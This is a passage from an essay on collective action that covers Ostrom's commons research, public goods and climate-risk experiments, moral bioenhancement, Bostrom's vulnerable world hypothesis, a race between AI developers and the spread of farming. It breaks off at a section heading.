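Ostrom also studied places where people had ruined a shared resource or were close to ruining it, and none of them met more than three of her eight principles. At Bodrum in Turkey, small-boat fishers had a successful coastal fishery until the 1970s, when the government encouraged some of them to build trawlers and rarely enforced the rule requiring trawlers to stay three miles offshore. The early profits attracted more boats, until the fleet was spending more than it earned. By 1983 about 400 fishers in six groups were competing for the same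 fish, and any limit would have hurt some groups more than others. At Alanya, further along the coast, about 100 fishers all used similar boats and managed to agree on rules.

The fishers of Mawelle in Sri Lanka took turns using their beach but failed to limit the number of nets. Each net was so large that it took at least eight men to haul in, and the beach had room for only two nets at a time. A rota gave every net its turn at the best hours, and the anthropologist Paul Alexander, who spent two years there, never saw a dispute about whose turn it was. But the way nets were owned encouraged people to build more. Each net had eight owners. With twenty nets, a man who left his one share jointly to two sons gave each of them a 320th of the catch, whereas a son who helped build a twenty-first net got a 168th. So the sons built new nets, and the total rose from 32 in 1933 to 71 by 1945 and 108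 by 1966, when twenty or thirty would have been enough.

The fishers knew what was happening, and many of them petitioned officials to enforce a legal cap on nets. Then a local businessman persuaded a member of parliament to help him register more. To keep the new nets from getting a turn, the other fishers skipped the last of the old nets as the rota neared the new ones and started again from number one. This worked at first, but the next attempt ended in a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure that the new nets got their turn. The fishers could run a complicated rota among themselves but had no power to keep anyone out, and the officials who had that power used it to help their political friends.

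People in the Mojave Desert couldn't agree that they had a groundwater problem. In 1964 California's water department denied that users were overdrawing two of the large basins there, while the local water agency called overdraft of the Mojave River's basins an "unquestionable fact". The agency sued to settle everyone's rights across the whole region at once, dealing mainly with the largest users. After years of political fighting, it suspended the lawsuit in 1974 without any limit on pumping. Users nearer Los Angeles had succeeded with similar legal tools, but they had started one basin at a time.

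Ostrom called her principles speculative and didn't claim that a commons needs all of them to survive. She had also drawn them from systems known to have lasted, so an incidental feature could easily be mistaken for a necessary one. When Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed over a hundred later studies in 2009, about two thirds supported the principles. That is respectable support, but trust among neighbours could produce both good rules and healthy pastures, and case studies can't easily separate the effect of the rules from the effect of trust.

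*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) compares two groups of fishers in Maine, which comes closer to holding the people constant. Lobster fishers helped shape the rules they fish under, and nearly all of them comply. Fishers of cod and similar species work under rules imposed from above and based on models they don't believe, and their compliance has been fairly low. Stocks of those fish have declined, while lobster catches rose sharply after 1986. Dietz and colleagues add that the lobster rules probably saved the fishery but didn't cause the increase in catches.

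### Playing for money in the laboratory

Experimenters can fix the rules, randomly assign people to different rules and pay them according to the results. The standard public goods game works like the common pot described earlier. Four players each receive 20 units, which they can later exchange for money, and privately decide how many to put in the pot. Each player then receives 0.4 units for every unit in the pot.

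| | Each player who gives 20 ends with | Each player who gives 0 ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four give | 32 | – |
| Three give, one free rides | 24 | 44 |
| One gives, three free ride | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |

A player who gives all 20 units ends up 12 units worse off than if they had given nothing, whatever the others do. Purely selfish players who understood the game would give nothing and end up with 20 units each.

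In cooperation experiments, players typically give about half of what they have in the first round, and less as the rounds go by. One experiment suggests that giving falls because many people base their gifts on what others give, rather than because people are selfish and need a few rounds to work out what pays. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had each subject fill in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average gift by the others. The game was played only once, so nobody could give in the hope of a later return. About a third of the subjects were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled 17 replications in 2018 and classified about a fifth of subjects as free riders and about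 six in ten as conditional cooperators.

A group made up mostly of conditional cooperators can still end up contributing almost nothing. Suppose three of them play with one free rider, and each gives the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. If the three start by giving their full 20, each sees an average of 13.3, because the free rider gave nothing. They give 13.3 in the next round, then 8.9, 5.9 and 4. All three would have kept giving everything if the fourth player had done the same, but someone who saw only the last round would think them nearly as selfish as the free rider.

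In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players see what each member of their group had given and pay to reduce that member's earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further someone fell below what the others gave. With this option, contributions no longer collapsed, and in groups that stayed together for ten rounds they rose almost to the maximum.

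The follow-up study, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), removed the obvious selfish reason for punishing free riders. The 240 students never met the same person twice, so punishing a free rider could improve his behaviour only for the benefit of strangers. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 from its target. Still, more than four in five students punished somebody at least once. In the table above, the free rider ends with 44 while the others get 24. If each of the three others spends 2 on punishment, he drops to 26 and would have done better to give. But each of them drops to 22 and would have been better off leaving the punishment to the other two. Fehr and Gächter stress that neither family ties nor the hope of a good reputation explains such behaviour. It looks more like anger. The result counts against the premise that people are selfish, since most of these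 students gave up money for people they would never meet.

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game in sixteen cities. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, many also punished people who had given more than they themselves had, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines or out of dislike for do-gooders. With punishment available, the average gift ranged from about 6 units in Athens to 18 in Boston. Because the rules were identical, these differences are evidence that people's dispositions affect how they cooperate. They aren't evidence for a fixed human nature, which would have led people everywhere to behave alike. Punishing the generous was more common where the rule of law was weak and people took a relaxed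 view of tax evasion, so institutions may well have helped to form these dispositions.

Another drawback of punishment is that it destroys money. Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), with 7,100 participants and 360 versions of the game. The option to punish consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings depended on the rest of the game, ranging from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent. The strongest predictor of that effect was whether players could talk to one another.

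### A disaster to avoid and a future to provide for

In public goods games, every extra unit contributed brings a return, but avoiding a catastrophe may depend on reaching a threshold. Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They gave 40 euros to each member of a six-person group. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a joint account, which had to reach 120 euros by the end, an average of 20 per player. If the group reached the target, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all their remaining money. The chance of this loss was 90 per cent for ten of the groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest.

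When the risk was 90 per cent, a player whose partners paid their share would keep 20 by paying his own, but could expect only 4 if he paid nothing and the group missed the target. One person couldn't raise 120 alone, though, so if the others weren't paying, he shouldn't either. This is a stag hunt, and the players weren't allowed to talk. Five of the ten groups reached the target. The other five narrowly missed it, which was the worst way to fail, because they had paid most of the money and still faced the 90 per cent risk. At 50 per cent, where paying and not paying were worth the same on average, one group in ten succeeded. None did at 10 per cent, but there the players were arguably right. Someone who paid nothing could expect to keep 36, compared with 20 for paying his share, so even a perfectly united group might have preferred the gamble.

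Half the groups failed even though they faced a nearly certain loss, which is not encouraging. But in a version by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011), groups succeeded much more often when players could announce how much they meant to give, even though the announcements weren't binding.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about how much a group must contribute is a more stubborn obstacle. Groups that knew the exact amount usually avoided the disaster, even when they didn't know how bad it would be, but groups that knew only a range nearly always failed. When the target is certain and everyone is contributing just enough, each player knows that holding back will cause the disaster. But suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Holding back one unit then raises the risk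 by only one percentage point, so a player with 40 at stake saves 1 and loses 0.4 on average. Every player has the same incentive to hold back each further unit, so contributions can keep falling until disaster occurs.

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Oliver Hauser and colleagues asked whether people would take less for the sake of later generations who could never repay them. Each generation had five players, who could each take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next generation. Otherwise, every later generation got nothing.

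When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, usually within a generation or two. Most players took 10 units or fewer, but a greedy minority did the damage. If two thirds of people take exactly 10 units and the rest take 20, one player taking 20 is enough to exhaust the pool, and the chance that a group of five has no such player is about 13 per cent.

In other groups the players voted. Each proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. With the same mix of people, at least three of the five would propose 10 about 79 per cent of the time, and the greedy ones would then have to accept it. Voting did even better in the experiment, where it consistently preserved the pool. Hauser and colleagues think it also reassured conditional cooperators, who no longer had to fear that their restraint was pointless. When the vote bound only some of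 the players, the rest could take what they liked, and the pool ran out again.

The experiment cleanly separates the effect of the rule from the effect of the people, because the players came from the same population and the rule alone turned near-certain failure into success. The result also counts against the idea that people are generally too short-sighted to care about later generations. However, the players sacrificed only a small amount of money, and a government or a company would be giving up much more.

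### Which of these conditions hold among AI developers

Dietz and colleagues say a commons is easier to govern when users can monitor it easily, the resource and the technology change at a moderate pace, people meet often enough to build trust, newcomers are easy to keep out, and users support enforcement. For AI, the shared resource is something like a margin of safety, which each developer can use up by moving faster or testing less.

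The small number of developers helps for Olson's reason as well as Hume's, because each can notice what the others do. Their leaders can meet, and they will be dealing with one another for years. But Ostrom ranked a small, stable group last among six things that help people adopt better rules. The first was a shared judgement that they will suffer if they don't adopt them. Developers and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, much as the water users of the Mojave disagreed about whether their basins were running dry. They also don't know where the danger begins, and cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups under that kind of uncertainty.

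Unlike a pasture that ends at a ridge, AI development mostly lacks clear boundaries. Anyone with enough money, chips and engineers can start building advanced AI, and published research makes it cheaper to catch up. If the current leaders held back, entry would become more attractive to others. Mawelle had the same problem with its fishing nets.

Monitoring AI is also harder than monitoring a pasture, where anyone can count the cows. Large data centres are conspicuous because they use so much electricity, but an outsider can't easily tell what the chips inside are computing, and a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In Ostrom's example, herders overgraze if inspectors make too many mistakes.

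AI also changes faster than a pasture does. Törbel's rule about winter hay was still in force when Netting studied the village, more than 450 years after its adoption. A limit on AI set at a particular amount of computing can become outdated within a few years, as developers learn to do more with the same chips. The villagers also had time to learn from mistakes, because an overgrazed meadow usually recovers. Small fines for a first offence make sense for a pasture, but much less sense for AI if the first offence could do irreversible harm.

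The herders of Törbel mostly harmed one another when they overgrazed, and they all had a vote on the rules, whereas most of the people a dangerous AI system might harm have no say in the companies that build it. An agreement that suited every developer could therefore still be bad for everyone else. Companies may also not be free to make such an agreement, because competition law in many countries restricts deals between rivals to hold back a product.

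Governments could supply some of the missing conditions. Licences for large chip purchases would create a rough boundary, inspections would make monitoring easier, and an exemption from competition law would let companies negotiate. The pace of change is harder to address, because the agreement itself would be largely meant to slow it.

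## Two drastic remedies: changing human motives and policing the world

Licences, inspections and exemptions from competition law don't change people's motives, and they leave most of people's lives unwatched. Some philosophers think humanity will need far more drastic remedies for dangerous technology. One proposal is to make people morally better with drugs or genetic engineering. Another is to watch everyone closely enough to stop any attempt at mass destruction, and to set up an authority that can overrule states.

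### Minds made for small groups

In *Unfit for the future* (2012), an article drawn from their book of the same name, Savulescu and Persson trace the problem to evolution. For most of the past 150,000 years, people lived in groups of at most 150, and human morality evolved to suit that life.

Their next premise is that harming people is easier than helping them. A careless driver can kill a pedestrian in a second, but a surgeon trains for years to save one. When people had only simple tools, nobody could do much harm. Technology has since increased their power to help, but it has increased their power to harm even more, and they could now wipe out all higher life on Earth.

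Moral feelings that worked well in a village work badly under these conditions. People care most about the near future and about those close to them. They feel responsible for harm they cause, but much less responsible for harm they allow or harm that many others helped to cause. A man who poisons a well that supplies a hundred people knows he is a murderer, but one of a billion polluters who together kill far more people can't trace any death to himself and barely feels guilty.

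Savulescu and Persson conclude that people won't deal with a problem like climate change voluntarily, so governments would have to force them. But democratic governments need votes, and voters have the same weaknesses as everyone else. Defenders of democracy sometimes reply with the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes. If each voter independently has a 51 per cent chance of picking the better of two policies, a majority of 10,001 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time. Savulescu and Persson argue that bias can reverse this result. If it lowers each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

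The theorem doesn't show whether voters are above or below 50 per cent. When players in the earlier experiment voted on how much to leave for later generations, most chose restraint. They gave up only a little money, but their votes don't support this argument, which assumes that most voters would choose otherwise.

The last premise is that moral education has had only modest success in more than two thousand years. Savulescu and Persson therefore call for research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or devices that act on the brain to strengthen people's moral motivation.

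This explanation relies mainly on people's dispositions, and it is weakest for large groups. Savulescu and Persson write that the more people share a resource, the more inevitable its ruin. Yet the large Spanish irrigation systems that Ostrom studied lasted, and nobody has suggested that this was because the farmers were unusually virtuous.

Persson and Savulescu later stressed how limited their claim was. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), they say only that biomedical treatment is likely to be one indispensable means among others. They admit that many of the biases they list have no treatment yet and may never have one. They don't expect oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have tested as a way to increase trust, to make people care more equally about friends and strangers. The proposal is still a research programme, so it can't help with any danger that arrives before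 the research succeeds.

### Who would give the treatment

Morally imperfect people would have to develop the treatment, decide who gets it and supervise its use. In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, Andersson presents this as a dilemma. If an institution writes the rules before anyone takes the treatment, the rules will reflect its members' moral defects. If people take the treatment first, no trustworthy institution will be there to oversee it.

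One reader replied to Andersson that the argument for enhancement only needs people to be fallible, rather than bad. People who usually decide well but occasionally fail catastrophically can use their good judgement at one time to guard against failure at another. Persson and Savulescu (2019) make a similar point in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*. Someone may know in a "cool hour" that she ought to fly less, but also that she will give in when a flight is convenient, so she might take a drug in advance to strengthen her resolve. Hume had the same idea of binding oneself in advance, but relied on magistrates rather than drugs.

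Biomedical moral enhancement would work for people who regret their weaknesses. A ruler who enjoys domination, or a racist who sincerely believes what he says, does not wish to be different. Persson and Savulescu concede that they don't see how to solve this "boot-strapping problem" satisfactorily. They add, correctly, that every method of moral improvement faces it, but the effects of bad teaching are easier to reverse than a harmful change to the brain.

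Another of Andersson's readers thought the treatment might spread without any government programme. Hospitals, banks and police forces would prefer applicants who could prove they had taken it, so ambitious people would take it whether or not they thought they needed to. But a further reply pointed out that employers may want something other than goodness, and a company might well choose a treatment that made its staff loyal. Loyal staff could be worse than ordinary ones in a race to build a dangerous product.

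### Moral progress by ordinary means

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell agree that humans evolved to be wary of outsiders, but think this wariness depends on circumstances. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they compare it to the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect predators. People turn against outsiders when they face violence, disease or scarcity, and become more generous when life is safe. Buchanan and Powell cite the abolition of slavery and the decline of war as evidence that better conditions and institutions can widen people's moral concern without drugs.

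Persson and Savulescu answer that an absence of hostility isn't the same as concern. People in a safe and prosperous country may happily trade with foreigners but care about them only as customers. Persson and Savulescu accept that there has been moral progress, but say it has been far slower than technological progress. People still learn about morality from the Buddha and Socrates, though the physics of that time is long out of date. Some biases also have nothing to do with threats. People favour their relatives even in rich and peaceful societies, and those who neglect their own old age don't do so out of fear of their future selves.

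The historical examples are also open to dispute. Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, points out that ending slavery in the United States took a civil war. He cites research suggesting that states have become more inclined to fight, and that wars are rarer only because states are now further apart on average. He also cites a statistical analysis which concludes that the decades since 1945 may be a lull between rare and very deadly wars. Fabiano suggests that a technology that made slavery's defenders see slaves as their equals could have prevented the American Civil War. But he is comparing the known harms of a real reform with a hypothetical treatment whose harms are unknown, and the slaveholders would have had to agree to take it.

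Much of this debate is about where human biases came from, but *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* points out that what ultimately matters is whether people can change them. A bias's origin doesn't settle that, since a new rule may easily change an ancient bias while a habit learned in childhood may be very hard to change.

Buchanan and Powell also observe that the threat of punishment affects behaviour much more than oxytocin does. Persson and Savulescu don't dispute this, but they ask who would vote for the punishments. International agreements that could solve climate change and global poverty have been proposed for decades, but voters in rich countries haven't been willing to make the sacrifices they require.

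This is a good reply when the victims are foreigners or people not yet born, but a much weaker one when the voters themselves are in danger. The villagers of Törbel limited their own herds because they wanted grass the next year, and Kant's devils accept laws for their own protection. So whether a dangerous technology calls for better people depends a good deal on whom it threatens and when.

### If the treatment worked

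In *An Unfit Future*, Coyne (2018) assumes for the sake of argument that moral enhancement is feasible but objects to it on principle. He denies that education is a form of it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work he discusses, distinguished the two on the grounds that a child can later argue with what her parents taught her, but not with a genetic change they chose before she was born.

Persson and Savulescu think that people who have had the treatment are unlikely to regret it, since without it they might have become criminals. Coyne calls this speculation outlandish. Even if people didn't regret the treatment, that would prove little, because it would have altered the judgement they used to assess it. They might no longer be able to regard their moral views as their own conclusions. Coyne notes that in 2008 the two philosophers wanted to make safe treatments compulsory, but had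 apparently dropped this by the time of their book.

He also points out that the likelihood of anyone using nuclear weapons depends on the surrounding military systems. Kinder officers, for example, would still have only a few minutes to decide whether a radar warning was real.

Greater moral motivation might even make some people more dangerous. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017) argues that enhancement could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agents and increase it from others. Andersson suspects that people with bad beliefs would act on them with more commitment. A man who takes bribes might stop after treatment, but someone who believes that humanity must die out for the sake of other animals may become more determined if he feels their suffering more keenly.

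### The urn of inventions

Even a good treatment would miss some people, and with certain technologies a few of them could cause a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented.

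Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret. The government could have closed every physics department, but the students would have wondered what was so dangerous, some would have worked it out, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informers, police raids and executions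 on the spot.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its exact form, it says that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

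1. States can't watch people well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

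Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### How bad people would have to be

In the "easy nukes" case, a small minority could cause a catastrophe even if everyone else were good. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, each of whom could destroy a city. Savulescu and Persson's argument requires typical human motives to be inadequate, whereas this one requires only a wide spread of motives and a weapon that anyone can make.

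For the same reason, improving people's motives would help very little. Suppose 10,000 people would use such a weapon, and devastating civilization could take anywhere from one to 10,000 attacks, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. A treatment that halved the number of attackers to 5,000 would prevent the disaster only if the number of attacks needed were between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

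A different danger, which Bostrom calls "safe first strike", requires no fanatics. If missile submarines were easy to find and nuclear weapons were easy to destroy on the ground, whichever superpower attacked first would ruin the other and escape almost unharmed. Both might prefer peace and still attack out of fear, as Hobbes's quiet people do. A change of motives could help a great deal here, because only a few governments would need to change. Bostrom says the situation would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

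In "worse global warming", Bostrom imagines millions of people each doing a little damage to a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. More generally, suppose some private action saves each person who takes it a small share of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would prevent disaster only if the saving were between the old threshold and 2 per cent.

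Finally, everyone might mean well, cooperate perfectly and still make a mistake. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that everyone believes is safe but converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Experts think the chance of this is negligible, but experts have miscalculated before. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Émile Torres (2016) argues that if dangerous technologies become widely accessible, errors could be an even greater threat than terrorism.

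### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that halting all technology would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. But if defence remains much harder than attack, this would only delay the danger. He argues that general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

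Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI systems would interpret the recordings as they arrive. If something looked suspicious, an officer would watch the recording and could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

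Policing the world would have to be almost perfect. If it caught 99 per cent of 8,000 attackers, the other 80 could still destroy 80 cities. Even if it wrongly accused only one person in 10,000, that would be about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up innocent people at that rate.

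A state's policing wouldn't stop the state itself from launching a first strike. Bostrom therefore also wants an authority that can make states cooperate when failing to do so would devastate civilization. It might be an international institution or a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. These weapons would ruin life behind the frontiers too, so Hobbes's reason for leaving kings without a ruler doesn't hold.

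Surveillance systems take years to build, but a black ball might come with only days of warning, so Bostrom suggests that states could build them in advance and leave them mostly unused. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

### Objections to the vulnerable world

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the phrase "if technological development continues" is ambiguous, because development can continue in many directions. In his view, picturing it as drawing balls at random from an urn, and then asking how to police whatever comes out, assumes that nobody can steer invention. He proposes mapping possible technologies and the steps that lead to them, so that people can recognise the dangerous ones, the black balls, and avoid developing them.

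This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who does recommend steering. But Ćirković is right that the drastic remedies become necessary only if selective restraint fails, and an image of an urn is no evidence that it will. How people have treated dangerous inventions is much better evidence.

A map of dangerous technologies would also show attackers where to look. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) remarks that merely naming a danger can help bring it about. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies.

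Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously, although for most of his life he implicitly believed the opposite, which he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis". To show how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they knew enough chemistry, one of them could use a spark and a little oxygen to make the sand burn in the carbon dioxide. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example is a fair answer to anyone who thinks easy mass destruction is impossible because it has never happened.

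Nielsen also notes that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less of a threat in a city with fire engines and flame-resistant materials. Bostrom agrees that a good enough defence would end a period of vulnerability. They differ more in mood than in substance, since Nielsen suspects there are ways out other than total surveillance, though he doesn't yet know which is most promising.

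Tyranny is the obvious danger of such surveillance. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that someone seized control of the system, the chance over fifty years would be about 40 per cent. Rebels would find it very hard to overthrow a ruler who could hear every conversation. A world authority would also leave people with nowhere to flee. Bostrom hopes technical safeguards could help, for instance by requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone uses the system. He also argues that building a system carefully in calm times could prevent a much worse one from being built in a crisis. That is possible, but the cameras would then already be in place for whoever came to power in the crisis.

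Persson and Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* also proposes giving up privacy to stop terrorists, so the two remedies overlap. Surveillance can do harm even under a decent government. In a *Book review*, Kaj Sotala objects that people would avoid harmless behaviour for fear of looking suspicious. As everyone became more cautious, once-normal behaviour would start to stand out, and people would become more cautious still.

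Ćirković fears that oppression would create more of the people surveillance is meant to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are. But if universal surveillance doubled the number of attackers from 8,000 to 16,000, a system that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 160 instead of 80.

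Nielsen also fears a surveillance state, but wonders whether surveillance could come with very strong guarantees of liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done people surprisingly little harm. The comparison is limited, because Apple can't arrest anyone. More hopefully, he points out that most surveillance agencies have worked with little outside oversight, so many safeguards have never been properly tried.

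### Well-meaning developers in a race

In a note to his paper, Bostrom applies his classification to a race to build superintelligent AI. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. He groups this with the first strike, because the incentives are dangerous even if nobody wants a disaster.

Suppose two such companies exist, and everyone at both cares only about safety. Each believes that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if it launches now, 10 per cent if it waits and its rival launches, and 1 per cent if both wait. In this stag hunt, either company should launch first if it thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that the other will launch.

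Moral enhancement wouldn't change that figure. Someone who cares ten times as much about a catastrophe gives all three risks ten times the weight, so the comparison between them stays the same. Enhancement could help if the developers also wanted money or fame. If a company valued the rewards of launching as much as a cut of 2 percentage points in the risk, it would launch once it saw a 22 per cent chance that its rival would. A treatment that removed its interest in those rewards would raise that threshold back to 44 per cent.

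Better motives might also help companies trust each other, provided that each could check that the other's leaders were honest and would stay in charge. Savulescu and Persson's point about shared responsibility applies to large companies, where a thousand engineers may each feel that their part is too small to matter. A treatment that made them feel responsible might lead some to refuse to work on an unsafe system. But if they resigned one by one, the company would be left with those who felt least responsible.

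Bostrom's remedies would change the situation instead. If both companies were in one country, its government could forbid either from launching its system until both systems had passed the same tests, so neither would have to fear that the other would go first. This would be ordinary regulation and wouldn't require a world authority. Voters wouldn't have to be altruists to support it, since they would be among the victims of a disaster. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, and perhaps also for the risk they create, much as a carbon tax charges polluters. A tax on catastrophic risk would have to be collected in advance, because nobody could collect it after the catastrophe.

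If the companies were in different countries, their governments would face the same choice, and Bostrom would want an authority above both governments. Putting cameras around everyone's necks would achieve nothing at this stage, since inspectors would only need access to two companies and their data centres. Mass surveillance would become relevant if the technology became cheap enough for small groups to build at home, so it matters a great deal whether the first developers publish or lose their designs.

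Neither remedy would help if both companies and both governments believed that a dangerous system was safe. Tests that everyone trusts can be wrong, as the calculations for Castle Bravo were. In that case, the developers would need more time and better science.

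## Farming and the possibility of a future that nobody chose

Bostrom's black balls would ruin a civilization quickly. Competition might also change how everyone lives over many generations, without a disaster and without anyone deciding on the change. Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this has happened before, when farming replaced hunting and gathering across most of the world.

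Farming produces more food per acre than foraging, so farmers could support larger populations. As their numbers grew, they fought foragers for land and usually won. The foragers could move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the foragers they displaced. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age bands had no way to reach an agreement across a continent.

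A tiny advantage in population growth has a large effect if it lasts. Suppose the number of farmers grows by 0.1 per cent a year and the number of foragers stays the same. After thirty years there are 3 per cent more farmers, which nobody would notice, but after three thousand years there are twenty times as many.

Bad character plays almost no part in this story. The foragers could have been patient, generous and loyal to one another and still have lost their land. The farmers didn't have to be greedy, since they had more children to feed. If Assadi is right, structure explains the spread of farming about as fully as it explains anything in history.

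### What the skeletons show

Archaeologists can use bones to study the health, though not the happiness, of people who died eight thousand years ago. Adult height depends partly on how well children ate and how often they were ill. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a systematic review found that height declined with the transition to farming in 14 analyses covering Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes such declines to a greater risk of famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

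Assadi's account also requires that farmers became more numerous while their health got worse. The central Mediterranean fits this well. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* presents evidence that early farmers there were smaller, but their population grew because women had children at shorter intervals. One explanation is that their bodies put less energy into growth and more into reproduction and fighting infection. A way of life can spread even if it makes each person worse off, as long as it produces enough extra people.

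But in some regions height stayed the same or rose. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* predicted people's heights from ancient DNA alone, and found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that predicted height fell sharply when farming arrived. So some of the decline in Europe was probably due to shorter people moving in rather than to worse childhoods. This weakens the claim that farming harmed people's health but strengthens the claim that farmers displaced foragers. Predicted height then rose again, probably because farmers and hunter-gatherers had children together, which would mean that some foragers joined the farmers rather than dying out. Genes for height can't explain the rise in signs of bone disease that archaeologists in the 1980s also linked to farming.

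In some places, people became slightly taller at first and shorter only later, which fits Assadi's argument less well. The first farmers there may have chosen sensibly and eaten better, with only their descendants worse off. They would then resemble the person with the electrical device, who accepts one harmless increase after another and regrets the total. Competition might have mattered mainly by preventing a return to foraging, which could no longer feed the larger population, especially with other farmers next door.

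There is good evidence that farming caused widespread harms that its first adopters could hardly have foreseen. The evidence that competition forced them to adopt it is weaker. We can't tell from skeletons whether a family took up farming because it was hungry, because its neighbours threatened it or because it liked bread. Even if people had foreseen the harms, many might have accepted them to have more children.

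### Who goes through the door

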